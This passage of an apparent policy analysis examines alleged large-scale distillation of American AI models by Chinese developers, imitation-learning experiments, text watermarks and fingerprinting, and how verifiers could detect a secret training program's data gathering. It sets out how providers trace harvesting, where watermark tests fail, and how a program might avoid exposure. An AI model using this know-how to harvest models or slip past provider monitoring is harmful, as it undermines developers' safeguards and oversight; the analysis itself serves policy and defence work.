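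By these accounts, most of the harvesting went through intermediaries that resell access to American models. Some developers also bought records of other people's conversations. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and kept the answers for training.

These are all allegations. Anthropic matched accounts to companies using technical records that it has mostly not published, and nobody outside the company has published a check of its counts. It also competes with the accused companies and supports the export controls that keep advanced chips from them. The counts may still be right, since a company is in a good position to count requests to its own servers, but it is harder for Anthropic to know whether each request went into a rival's training data.

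### The replies

The three companies named in February had not responded when TechInformed covered the accusation. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

The Chinese government has said more. In July its Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations as lacking any actual evidence and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology). After the September advisory, the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026,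 *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The Foreign Ministry urged the United States not to make unfounded accusations (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, Associated Press).

The ministry's other argument was about timing. According to CyberScoop, White House adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3, without explaining how the government knew. Fable 5 went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported a Moonshot employee's joke that the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days.

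Two weeks is far too short to build a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch, but it is long enough for a round of fine-tuning, and Moonshot could have been harvesting outputs from older Claude models for months. So the joke is a good answer to the claim that K3 is a copy of Fable 5, but not to the claim that Moonshot trained K3 on harvested text.

The agencies nevertheless repeat the claim that Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5 for K3. Anthropic's report, published two days later, does not support this. It attributes 23 million exchanges to Moonshot but says the campaigns Anthropic found targeted the older Opus models. The only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up because of the model's safeguards. The agencies may have other evidence. OpenAI's president thought it was too early to tell whether K3 had learned from OpenAI's models, according to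 The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

### How much text the campaigns collected

Anthropic has not published the average length of an exchange, but 5,000 tokens is a reasonable assumption, enough for a detailed question, some code and some reasoning. At that length, the 44.8 million exchanges would total about 220 billion tokens, or 0.3% of the 76 trillion that the program in the worked example would want for pretraining. The 190 million exchanges in the September report would total 950 billion tokens, or 1.25%.

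Even if the exchanges were ten times as long, the smaller total would be only 3% of the 76 trillion tokens. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that rate, and at 5,000 tokens per exchange, a program would need about 14 years to collect 76 trillion tokens.

For post-training, however, 220 billion tokens is a lot. Singhal and colleagues found that the benefit of fine-tuning had nearly levelled off at 100 billion. The usable amount is probably well below the total, because harvesters discard bad answers and some exchanges never produced new training material. Zhipu, for example, used most of its 3.4 million exchanges to clean up text it had already collected.

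The cost would be trivial for a state. At $15 per million tokens, the price Erdil and colleagues used for Grok 4, 220 billion tokens would cost $3.3 million and 950 billion would cost $14 million, compared with about $20 billion for the hidden chips.

But the program could generate that much text itself. An open-weight model with 100 billion active parameters would use about 4.5 × 10²² FLOP to produce 220 billion tokens. The hidden cluster could do that in four minutes at its training efficiency, or about 40 minutes at a tenth of that efficiency. Harvesting is worthwhile only if the foreign model's answers are better than anything the program's own teacher models can generate.

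This puts a rough ceiling on the value of harvesting. The program can download an open-weight model that is three to eight months behind the best closed models on sale, so at the start a closed teacher could add at most those months of progress. However, Chinese companies make the best open models. If harvesting helped them as much as the agencies think, an effective crackdown would also slow the open models, and the secret program's free teachers would fall further behind.

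### Whether harvesting made the Chinese models good

The NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development. But a company can put a lot of effort into collecting data that helps only a little, especially when the data is cheap, and the agencies publish no estimate of how much worse the models would have been without distillation.

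Their chronology is also inconsistent. They list a dozen American models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before at least half of those models were on sale.

| Teacher listed for V3 and R1 | Public release |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
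| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The list also includes two Gemini 2.5 previews, which appeared in spring 2025. Of the 12 models, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps one of their smaller versions are old enough for their outputs to have been used to train the original V3 or R1.

The agencies may have meant the whole family of models, since DeepSeek updated both during 2025 and released V3.2 in December. In that case the list is possible, but the period they give is wrong, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in late September. Either way, the list can't explain how DeepSeek made the model that surprised many people in January 2025. The answers from OpenAI's models in DeepSeek's web data may have helped with that model.

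That date matters because Chinese models came closest to American ones in January 2025. SCSP tracks the gap with Epoch AI's capability index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. On its chart, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by about 26 points in September 2023 and about 3 when R1 appeared. By November 2025 the gap had grown back to about 9 points. In a later comparison, K3 scored 158 and Fable 5 scored 163, a gap of 5.

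So the gap widened during a year when, according to the agencies, these companies were harvesting on an industrial scale. This is some evidence against the view that harvesting is the core of their progress, but it doesn't refute it, since the gap might have widened more without harvesting. SCSP itself warns that the narrowing doesn't show what caused it. It credits Chinese companies with real engineering advances and notes that the effects of those advances can't be distinguished from the effects of distillation using benchmark scores.

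In an April 2026 White House memo, Kratsios made the more modest claim that distillers cannot replicate the full capabilities of American models but can sell similar ones more cheaply, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes the distilled models as only appearing to match the American ones.

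DeepSeek V4 Pro did better on the tests DeepSeek chose than on CAISI's. That would fit with training on a foreign model's outputs, since imitation might well help more with familiar kinds of question than with new ones. However, tuning a model to public benchmarks would produce the same pattern without any foreign outputs.

Training the same frontier model twice, with and without the harvested text, would settle the argument, but nobody has published such a test. The controlled evidence comes from smaller models.

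### What experiments on imitation have found

An influential early result suggested that harvesting barely works. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitators' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitators closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the imitation data covered heavily.

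Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained on ChatGPT's outputs learned its confident tone and tidy structure. More imitation data did not help much, but starting from a larger base model did. They also found that imitating a teacher model on one narrow task, such as answering a certain kind of factual question, worked much better than imitating it in general.

That was in 2023, when the answers were short and contained no reasoning. Four teams got very different results in early 2025 by using long reasoning traces. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,000 difficult questions with traces from a Google model, which showed its reasoning at that time, and used them to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model in 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The Alibaba model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and then to 56.7% when it was made to think for longer,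 compared with 60% for the Google model.

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the same Alibaba model on 817 carefully chosen problems, with worked solutions from people and other models. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) also used this model, and DeepSeek fine-tuned the model's base version on the examples it had produced for R1.

| Experiment | Training examples | AIME score before | AIME score after |
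|---|---|---|---|
| *s1* | 1,000 | 26.7% | 50.0% |
| *LIMO* | 817 | 16.5% | 57.1% |
| Li, Cao and colleagues | 17,000 | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek | 800,000 | – | 72.6% |

(The earlier scores differ because the teams tested the model in different ways.)

The first thousand examples made most of the difference. When *s1* trained on all 59,000 examples it had gathered, the score rose to 53.3%, one more correct answer out of 30. Training on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples helped further. But the value of an extra trace falls very quickly, at least in high school mathematics.

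Li, Cao and colleagues trained the student on traces that ended in wrong answers, and it did only 3.2% worse than with correct ones. It did much worse when they shuffled the steps of the traces or deleted some. So the student was mainly learning a way of working, such as trying an approach, checking it and going back. The mathematics was presumably in the model already, since Alibaba had trained it on a great deal of mathematical text.

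This makes the two sets of results easier to reconcile. Imitation can draw out abilities that a base model gained in pretraining, but it is a poor way to add knowledge the model lacks. This also weakens the case for large-scale harvesting. If a few thousand traces can teach the method, any competent teacher will do, including R1, which has been free to download since January 2025.

DeepSeek also found that, for a model of modest size, imitating a strong teacher worked better than extensive reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's examples scored 72.6% on the AIME, while the same base model given a long course of reinforcement learning without a teacher scored 47.0%.

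These experiments are almost two years old, and the questions had short, checkable answers. Agents' work seems harder to copy. The smaller model that Prime Intellect fine-tuned on GLM-5.1's attempts improved a lot on an easier test of tool use, but it stayed far below the developer's finished version on a harder one. Training on more attempts might have closed more of this gap, which could be why the reported campaigns concentrated on coding and tool use.

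Anthropic's own research on distilling Claude found significant gains in reasoning, coding and work as an agent from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. It also found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the harvested text contained little about those subjects. This is plausible, because general reasoning helps with almost any subject. Anthropic gives no figures, so the gains can't be compared with what an open-weight teacher would have provided.

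### Whether a student can pass its teacher

In the simplest case, a student model can't surpass its teacher, or not by much. The student in *s1* scored a little below its Google teacher, and DeepSeek's scored below R1, which reached 79.8%. A program that only imitated would end up slightly behind the model it copied and would have to wait for a better one.

One way around this is to average out a teacher's mistakes. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000, roughly the level of a casual club player. When the model always chose the move to which it assigned the highest probability, it played at around 1,500. Different players blunder in different ways, so the most common move in a position is often better than a typical player's move.

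The effect has limits. A model trained on the games of players rated up to 1,500 did not play better than they did, probably because the players' mistakes were too similar. A harvester could use the effect by asking a model one question many times and keeping the most common answer, or by asking several providers' models. Neither method would correct an error that all the answers share.

The student can also learn from several teachers with different strengths. The American agencies accuse the Chinese developers of trying to distil the best capabilities of each American model. A student that learned coding from one model and mathematics from another could be better overall than both, without beating either at its speciality.

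Reinforcement learning is the most important way for a model to surpass the teacher model whose outputs it was trained on. The program can first train its model on harvested text, then improve it through graded attempts that don't involve the teacher. DeepSeek got significant further gains from reinforcement learning after distillation. It also concluded that going beyond the existing frontier might still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning, both of which need chips.

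Kimi K3 may outperform the models whose outputs it was trained on. Anthropic's report suggests that Moonshot learned mainly from Opus models, and K3 generally beats Claude Opus 4.8 but trails Fable 5 on benchmarks that Moonshot published, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. However, Moonshot chose those benchmarks and had plenty of other training data.

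Reinforcement learning helps less with work that can't be checked automatically, such as choosing research ideas. A program could train its model to copy a better model's choices, but it couldn't easily tell when those choices were wrong.

### When the best models are not for sale

A provider can prevent harvesting by not selling the model. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time of its September report, and says it has seen no attempts to distil either. All the campaigns it found targeted models on general sale.

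Harvesters seem to care about using the newest teacher. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Some experiments suggest that harvesters put too much weight on this. In *OpenThoughts* (2025), Guha, Marten and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba taught reasoning better than R1, although R1 did better on the tests. The quality of a model's explanations evidently matters separately from its own ability, so a program that could harvest only the second-best models might lose less than the difference in scores implies.

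Withholding a model probably delays harvesting more than it prevents it. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper versions for customers, as Anthropic notes, so some of what a withheld model can do reaches the public in weaker form, and a harvester can collect it. If a developer used its best model privately for six months before selling anything comparable, a student model relying on harvested text would be at least six months behind in whatever it could learn only by imitation.

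Governments can also withhold models. Chen and Li mention American export controls that temporarily cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026. Short of cutting off access, the agencies recommend that companies subtly alter the answers they give suspected harvesters. A program that could not tell altered answers from normal ones would have to test everything it collected. This would be easy for code with good tests but much harder for research advice, which is also where a better teacher model would help most.

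How much any of this would hold back a secret program depends on the agreement. Under the strict draft, lawful models would stop improving, so what the program could learn from foreign models would be fixed. Chinese companies may already hold most of the outputs they need. If Anthropic's counts are right, Alibaba's exchanges from May to July alone would come to about 750 billion tokens, and the program could copy whatever Alibaba kept.

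Under Plan A, foreign models would keep improving and the program would want new answers from them. But American and Chinese companies would be under the same capability ceiling, so the state's own lawful models might be nearly as good as the foreign ones. The program could run copies of these domestic models privately and see their full reasoning traces and the probability of every token. It would need foreign answers only for skills in which its own country's companies were still behind.

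## Whether gathering data would expose the program

Asking a foreign model for those answers would leave a record with the company that runs it. Most other ways of getting data leave less of a record. Whatever the source, a verifier has to establish that someone is collecting training data, that a particular state is behind it, and that the data is for a forbidden training run. Strong evidence of one can be very weak evidence of another. If Anthropic's counts are right, Alibaba collected well over 100 million answers from Claude in three months. But Alibaba openly trains and sells models, so this is hardly any evidence that China has a hidden cluster.

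### What each source of data leaves behind

The state would leave the least evidence by using copies of data that its companies already hold, because no foreigner would take part in the transfer. A verifier would probably learn of the transfer only from someone involved or from an intercepted message. The verifier would then have to show that the copy was meant for a hidden cluster and not for another audited one.

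Public downloads leave records with whoever hosts the files. A host might see that an address in a certain country had downloaded a huge dataset. That would be good evidence that someone had collected the data and some evidence of which country was involved, but almost no evidence of why, because so many people use these datasets lawfully. Large-scale crawling is easier to notice because thousands of websites could record it, but search engines and lawful AI companies also crawl the web.

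Anyone who learns that a state has ordered its hospitals, factories and ministries to hand over records knows which state gave the order, but its purpose is again harder to determine. China's government openly encourages institutions to build datasets for AI, so a verifier who obtained such an order would still need to find out which model the records were for.

Hired experts can reveal more about the purpose of the data, because they see the tasks the buyer wants. A data vendor's files are also evidence, and hackers can expose them, as Mercor's breach showed. But the vendor may not know who the final customer is, and a lawful AI company might well order the same tasks.

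Foreign model providers are the data source most likely to expose the program. A provider handles every request on its own computers and can record the content, timing and payment. It may also be based in the country that most wants to detect the program.

### How providers trace harvesting

A single harvesting request usually looks ordinary. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Harvesting becomes visible when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on such a prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

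That pattern is strong evidence that someone is collecting training data. Anthropic says it used IP addresses, request metadata, and details of the technical infrastructure to work out who was responsible. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic had high confidence in all three attributions it published in February 2026.

| Developer | Signals that Anthropic reports |
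|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns, shared payment methods, and metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

Shared payments and synchronised traffic show that a group of accounts belongs together, but not who runs them. Metadata that leads to a named researcher is much better evidence of that, provided that Anthropic interpreted it correctly. Outsiders can't check the interpretation without seeing the metadata.

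The best signals also depended on the harvesters being ordinary companies. Moonshot's senior staff have public profiles. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before the company released the model it was training, so it could follow the campaign from the first requests to the launch. A secret program would have no public launch, and its staff may not be publicly known. A provider could find the same suspicious pattern but learn only that somebody well organised was harvesting its model.

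Correctly attributing data harvesting to a company would not establish the state's role. The NSA, CISA and FBI judge that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns they describe, but awareness does not show that it ordered the harvesting, and is even weaker evidence that it used the results in a hidden cluster.

In their September advisory, the three agencies recommend that American AI companies do three things:

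- **Detect harvesting.** Companies should look for abnormal prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour. Warning signs include new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, usage out of proportion to the subscription, and traffic on the scale of a large business.
- **Alter their answers.** Companies should subtly change what they send to suspected harvesters.
- **Share intelligence.** Model providers, cloud platforms and resellers should compare what they see, because a campaign spread over many services can look small to each of them.

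Detection mainly shows that someone is collecting data, and it will sometimes flag a startup whose product has suddenly become popular. Sharing intelligence helps more with attribution, since a user who is anonymous at one company may be identified at another. Altered answers make the data less useful to the harvester whether or not anyone identifies it. If the alterations were distinctive enough, they might also turn up later in a model trained on them, which would be evidence of where its training data came from.

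### Marks that a teacher leaves in its student

Providers can leave such evidence more systematically by watermarking their models' text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 2026) announced that new Claude models would watermark their text worldwide to comply with European Union rules. Around 190 organisations have signed the code of practice on marking AI-generated content, and other major developers are adding their own watermarks.

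The watermark uses word choices that hardly matter to the reader. After "The weather today was cold and", Claude might be equally likely to write "overcast" or "grey", and would normally use a random number to choose between them. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice instead. The text reads the same, but anyone with the key can check whether the choices match it more often than chance would explain.

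A student trained on enough of this text can pick up a faint preference for the same choices. Researchers call such a watermark radioactive. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that students trained on watermarked reasoning improved about as much at school mathematics as students trained on unmarked text, so the watermark did not make the teacher's text noticeably less useful.

A worked example shows why a faint preference can be enough. Some watermarks, including the kind studied in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026), use the key to sort possible next tokens into a green list and a red list, and make the teacher favour green. Suppose that ordinary text is 50% green and a student's text is 50.5% green. In 1,000 tokens, chance alone typically moves the share by about 1.6 percentage points, so the difference is invisible. In a million tokens it moves the share by only about 0.05 points, and an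 excess of half a point is ten times that. (This treats the tokens as independent, which real tests have to correct for.)

The largest test of such methods comes from Meta. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) trained 1,200 students for each of three versions of a watermark, using mathematical reasoning from one teacher. The versions differ in how many preceding tokens the watermark uses to settle each choice. The researchers then tried to recognise the students from about a million tokens of their answers, without seeing their parameters. The table gives the share of students that each test identified with its false-positive rate set at one in a thousand.

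| Preceding tokens used | New test | Earlier test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 29% |
| 2 | 66% | 12% |
| 3 | 45% | 1.3% |

The earlier test counts the student's token choices. The new one takes a small model that was never trained on watermarked text and calculates how its parameters would have to change to make the suspect's answers more likely. It does the same for text that the teacher generated with the real key, and for text generated with 999 decoy keys that the teacher's owner never used in its service. After removing the changes that unmarked models share, the test ranks all 1,000 keys by how closely their parameter changes match the suspect's. If the suspect has no connection with the real key, that key has a 1-in-1,000 chance of ranking first.

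A match is therefore strong evidence, but failing to find one is only weak evidence of innocence. In the hardest version, the test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the student model's reasoning examples carried the watermark. The verifier also has to ask about the right subject, since Chang and colleagues found almost nothing when they questioned student models trained on mathematics about programming. Later reinforcement learning left the students detectable, but some other kinds of training weakened the signal. All the students were small, with at most 8.2 billion parameters, and each was trained on only 1,900 examples. Nobody has published a comparable test on a frontier model trained on mixed data.

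Claude's own watermark has further limits. It is sparse in factual text and in code, where a wrong symbol can break a program, and the reported campaigns concentrated on coding and the use of software tools. The exchanges Anthropic has counted also took place before August 2026, so most or all of that text presumably carries no watermark. The watermark also does not identify the customer, so even a perfect match could not show who sent the requests.

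Harvesters sometimes collect grades instead of answers, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) describes a way to mark grades too. A student model trained only on a teacher's scores still acquired detectable habits in how it laid out answers and which solution strategies it chose.

Without a deliberate mark, a verifier has to rely on quirks, such as whether a student repeats phrases its teacher often uses or calls itself by the teacher's name. These are much weaker evidence, because a student can pick up a well-known model's habits from ordinary web pages, such as those with OpenAI answers in DeepSeek's pretraining data. Researchers are working on more careful fingerprints, but *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that methods for detecting distillation often need the teacher's owner to have added a watermark in advance.

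All these tests require the verifier to be able to question the student, and some also require its parameters, but a secret program offers neither. If inspectors or a defector provided a copy of the model, the watermark might reveal whose outputs it had learned from, but the copy itself would be much better evidence of a violation. The tests are more useful on models sold by the state's lawful companies. They could show that one of those companies had trained on a foreign model's outputs, and the secret program might have been able to copy those outputs from the company.

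### How much a suspicious signal proves

When lawful companies gather the same kinds of data as a secret program, a signal is weaker evidence of a program the more often lawful companies produce it. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a verifier thinks there is a 5% chance that a state has a secret program, then sees a large, unexplained order for graded tasks. If the chance of seeing such an order is 60% with a program and 50% without one, the order raises the verifier's estimate only to about 6%.

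Out of 1,000 states in this position, 50 would have a program, and 30 of those would place a suspicious order. Of the 950 states without a program, 475 would also place one. So only 30 of the 505 states with a suspicious order would have a program, or about 6%. The verifier learns almost nothing from the order, because the probability of a program was already 5% without it.

Now suppose that an agreement cuts the lawful rate from 50% to 5%. Thirty states with a program still produce the signal, but only about 48 of the others do, and the probability rises to about 39%. The order is the same as before, and only the behaviour of everyone else has changed. In general:

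P(program given signal) = 0.05 × 0.6 / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × f)

Here f is the chance that lawful companies produce the signal when there is no program.

| Chance of the signal from lawful companies | Probability of a program after a signal | Probability after no signal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 14% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 39% | 2.2% |
| 1% | 76% | 2.1% |

The agreement could bring f down without banning large orders by requiring lawful companies to declare them, so that only an undeclared order counted as a signal. Such a rule would probably matter most under Plan A, because the strict draft would leave so few lawful buyers that f might be low anyway.

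A 39% probability is high enough to justify asking the state for an explanation or looking harder for hidden chips, but nobody should impose sanctions because of one odd purchase. A second signal of the same strength would raise the probability to about 88% if the two were independent, but often they would not be. For example, a boom in lawful AI development could cause a surge in both task orders and web crawling, and a verifier who counted these as separate evidence would become too confident.

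The answer also depends on the government's initial estimate, so two honest governments could see the same invoice and disagree about what to do. With f at 5%, the same signal would raise an estimate of 1% to 11%, and an estimate of 20% to 75%.

The program might also react to the new rules by giving up some data to avoid exposure. If this cut its chance of producing the signal from 60% to 20%, a signal would raise the probability that such a program exists to only 17%. But if the program needed that data, the rules would have slowed it without catching it.

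Evidence from a student model would be far stronger than the order for graded tasks, if a verifier could get it. In the best case in Chang and colleagues' experiment, a student of the watermarked teacher was 790 times as likely to fail the test as a model that had not learned from that teacher. If a verifier had put the chance that a model learned from the teacher at 5%, a failed test would raise it to about 98%. The order for graded tasks was only 1.2 times as likely with a secret program as without one, or 12 times under the stricter rules.

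### Checking the data behind declared runs

A registration rule would work better if lawful companies could prove what they had trained on. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way to do this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The developer gives the verifier its training data, its code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Repeating the whole run to check that it produces the same model would take as much computing as the original, so the verifier repeats only a few short stretches and covers the rest with tests that need less computing.

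One of these tests relies on the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. For any passage, they define:

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the passage

Suppose a model's average loss on unseen text is 3.2 at two successive checkpoints. At the first, its loss on a passage is also 3.2, so memorisation, the difference between the two losses, is zero. At the second, its loss on the passage is 3.0, so memorisation is 0.2. The model was probably trained on the passage between the two checkpoints. In experiments with a small version of GPT-2 trained on 8.8 billion tokens, memorisation was highest, on average, just after the stretch of training that included the text. Checking 1% of the data in this way would add about 1.3% to the computation needed for the run.

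After training, a dishonest developer might try to invent a dataset that seems to lead to the finished model. To prevent this, the method derives the model's starting parameters and the order of the data from a hash, a short code calculated from the dataset. Changing a single character of the data changes the hash and therefore the entire order, so the invented dataset would no longer fit the checkpoints.

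The method has serious limitations. It doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the model produces the data as it trains. Reinforcement learning has become a large part of training since 2023. The method can also miss small additions to the data. The verifier needs suitable hardware and access to the developer's most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues leave confidentiality to others.

More importantly for a secret program, a proof of this kind can check only a declared training run. A verifier also can't account for data the way it accounts for chips, because a company can prove that it used 10,000 graded tasks in a lawful model while the secret program uses copies of the same tasks.

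### What verification proposals do about data

The main proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on chips and mostly leave data to be checked once a training run is known. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers three goals: locating AI chips, ensuring that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that an evaluation tests the right model. Its goals do not include monitoring who gathers data.

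Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

The technical layers could confirm that a declared run used the models, data and code that its owner claims. To rule out undeclared runs, the verifier has to account for all the computing in known data centres and show that there are no hidden ones. The three layers that depend on people are the useful ones for detecting a secret program's data gathering. Baker and colleagues think these could be ready soonest, because they need no new technology, but say it is unclear how well they would work. That depends on how many people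 know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

The strict draft by Scher and colleagues covers data in more detail than either of these proposals. Anyone planning a run of more than 10²² FLOP would have to report all the training data and code in advance, and inspectors could refuse permission if they did not get enough access. They would read the data under supervision, with a log of what they looked at, and could not take copies.

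The draft could also restrict research on data. It counts data curation and data generation among the methods used to create frontier models. Article VIII of a version published to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* restricts improving those methods in ways that would make models more capable or development more efficient. A better technique for writing synthetic data could easily qualify. But the draft does not restrict merely collecting data.

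If a verifier found suspicious data gathering, the draft agreement would allow a challenge inspection based on credible information. The suspected state would have to open the site within 24 hours, and would face at most 20 inspections a year. But the agreement's executive council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of itself. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could presume a refusal to be a sign of a violation, but inspectors still couldn't enter the site.

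The draft also relies on whistleblowers. It would protect employees, contractors and suppliers who report a violation, and offer them and their families asylum. This could cover someone who writes graded tasks for an unnamed client and begins to wonder what the tasks are for.

### People who know

Beri and Baker (2026) studied past whistleblowers in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries.

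At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and most of these were mid-level employees or executives. At least 87% seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. Financial rewards were rarely available, but money was part of the motive in 27% of cases. At least 67% made their first report within a year of discovering the problem. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and at least 13% received death threats.

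At least 90% also knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, which is a reason to doubt that data contractors would be the main source of reports about a secret program. A contractor may know only that a client wants difficult questions about machine learning, which is neither illegal nor alarming. The managers who combine those questions with other data and send them to a hidden cluster would know much more. A verifier should probably want to hear from both, since the little a contractor knows might make sense when combined with other evidence.

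The wrongdoing lasted a median of three years in cases where it was continuous and had a known end date. A hundred-day training run could finish well within that time. But a program that needs a decade or more to reach its goal, as the AI Futures Project expects under Plan A, would have to keep its secret much longer than most of these organisations did.

The study can't show how likely someone is to report a secret program, because its sample contains only well-known whistleblowers who succeeded. It leaves out employees who kept quiet and organisations that nobody exposed. Nearly three quarters of the cases were American, and the risks of reporting a military secret in an authoritarian state could be much greater than any in the sample.

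Even so, the number of people who understand the program matters. Suppose each of them has a 0.1% chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others. This figure is also made up.

| People who understand the program | Chance of a report within one year | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2% | 7% |
| 200 | 18% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 95% |

The independence assumption probably makes the larger figures too high, because people in one organisation share loyalties and fears. But a program that needs hundreds of informed staff to prepare its data takes a noticeably greater risk than one that needs 25. These staff are in addition to the people who run the chips and train the model.

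A whistleblower's report is not proof either. Beri and Baker note that the SEC, the American financial regulator, received about 25,000 tips and complaints in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. Many of the other tips may have been truthful, but an AI agency would need enough staff to tell good tips from bad ones. Beri and Baker recommend large rewards, protection from retaliation, anonymous reporting, and American visas for foreign whistleblowers. The visas seem especially relevant here because the people who know most about a secret program would live under the government that runs it.

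### What watching data would cost

Rules on data gathering would mostly affect people who have nothing to do with a secret program. The case for any rule depends on how much it would improve the evidence and how much ordinary work it would disrupt.

Restricting downloads of public text would do more harm than good. Thousands of researchers use web archives and open datasets, and many could not afford to build their own. Requiring a licence for each download would burden all of them but barely hinder a state whose companies already had copies.

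Dagher's proposed customer checks for data vendors look much better. Even if a register of unusually large orders were added, they would affect dozens of companies rather than thousands of students. The main difficulty is trade secrets, since an order for training tasks can reveal a company's plans to anyone who reads the register.

Monitoring the customers of AI models intrudes more on privacy. To find harvesters, a provider has to examine patterns in everyone's requests, and people now ask these models about their health, their marriages and their unpublished research. Anthropic was able to trace accounts to particular researchers, which shows how much a provider can learn about its users. Sharing those signals with other companies and governments spreads that knowledge further. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and startups because harvesters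 often used those routes, so legitimate users in those groups face more scrutiny. Watermarks intrude less, since they carry no information about the customer.

Inspecting training data raises a similar problem. Scher and colleagues expect the data to include medical records, banking data, trade secrets and classified material, so their draft would limit copying and require access to be logged. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that unrestrained verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power among those who do the checking.

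Restricting research on data curation and generation would do the most harm to open science. The strict draft might make some of the work behind open projects such as *Olmo 3* illegal. The restriction could also slow a secret program, but without published recipes for comparison, inspectors would struggle to recognise an order that is too large.
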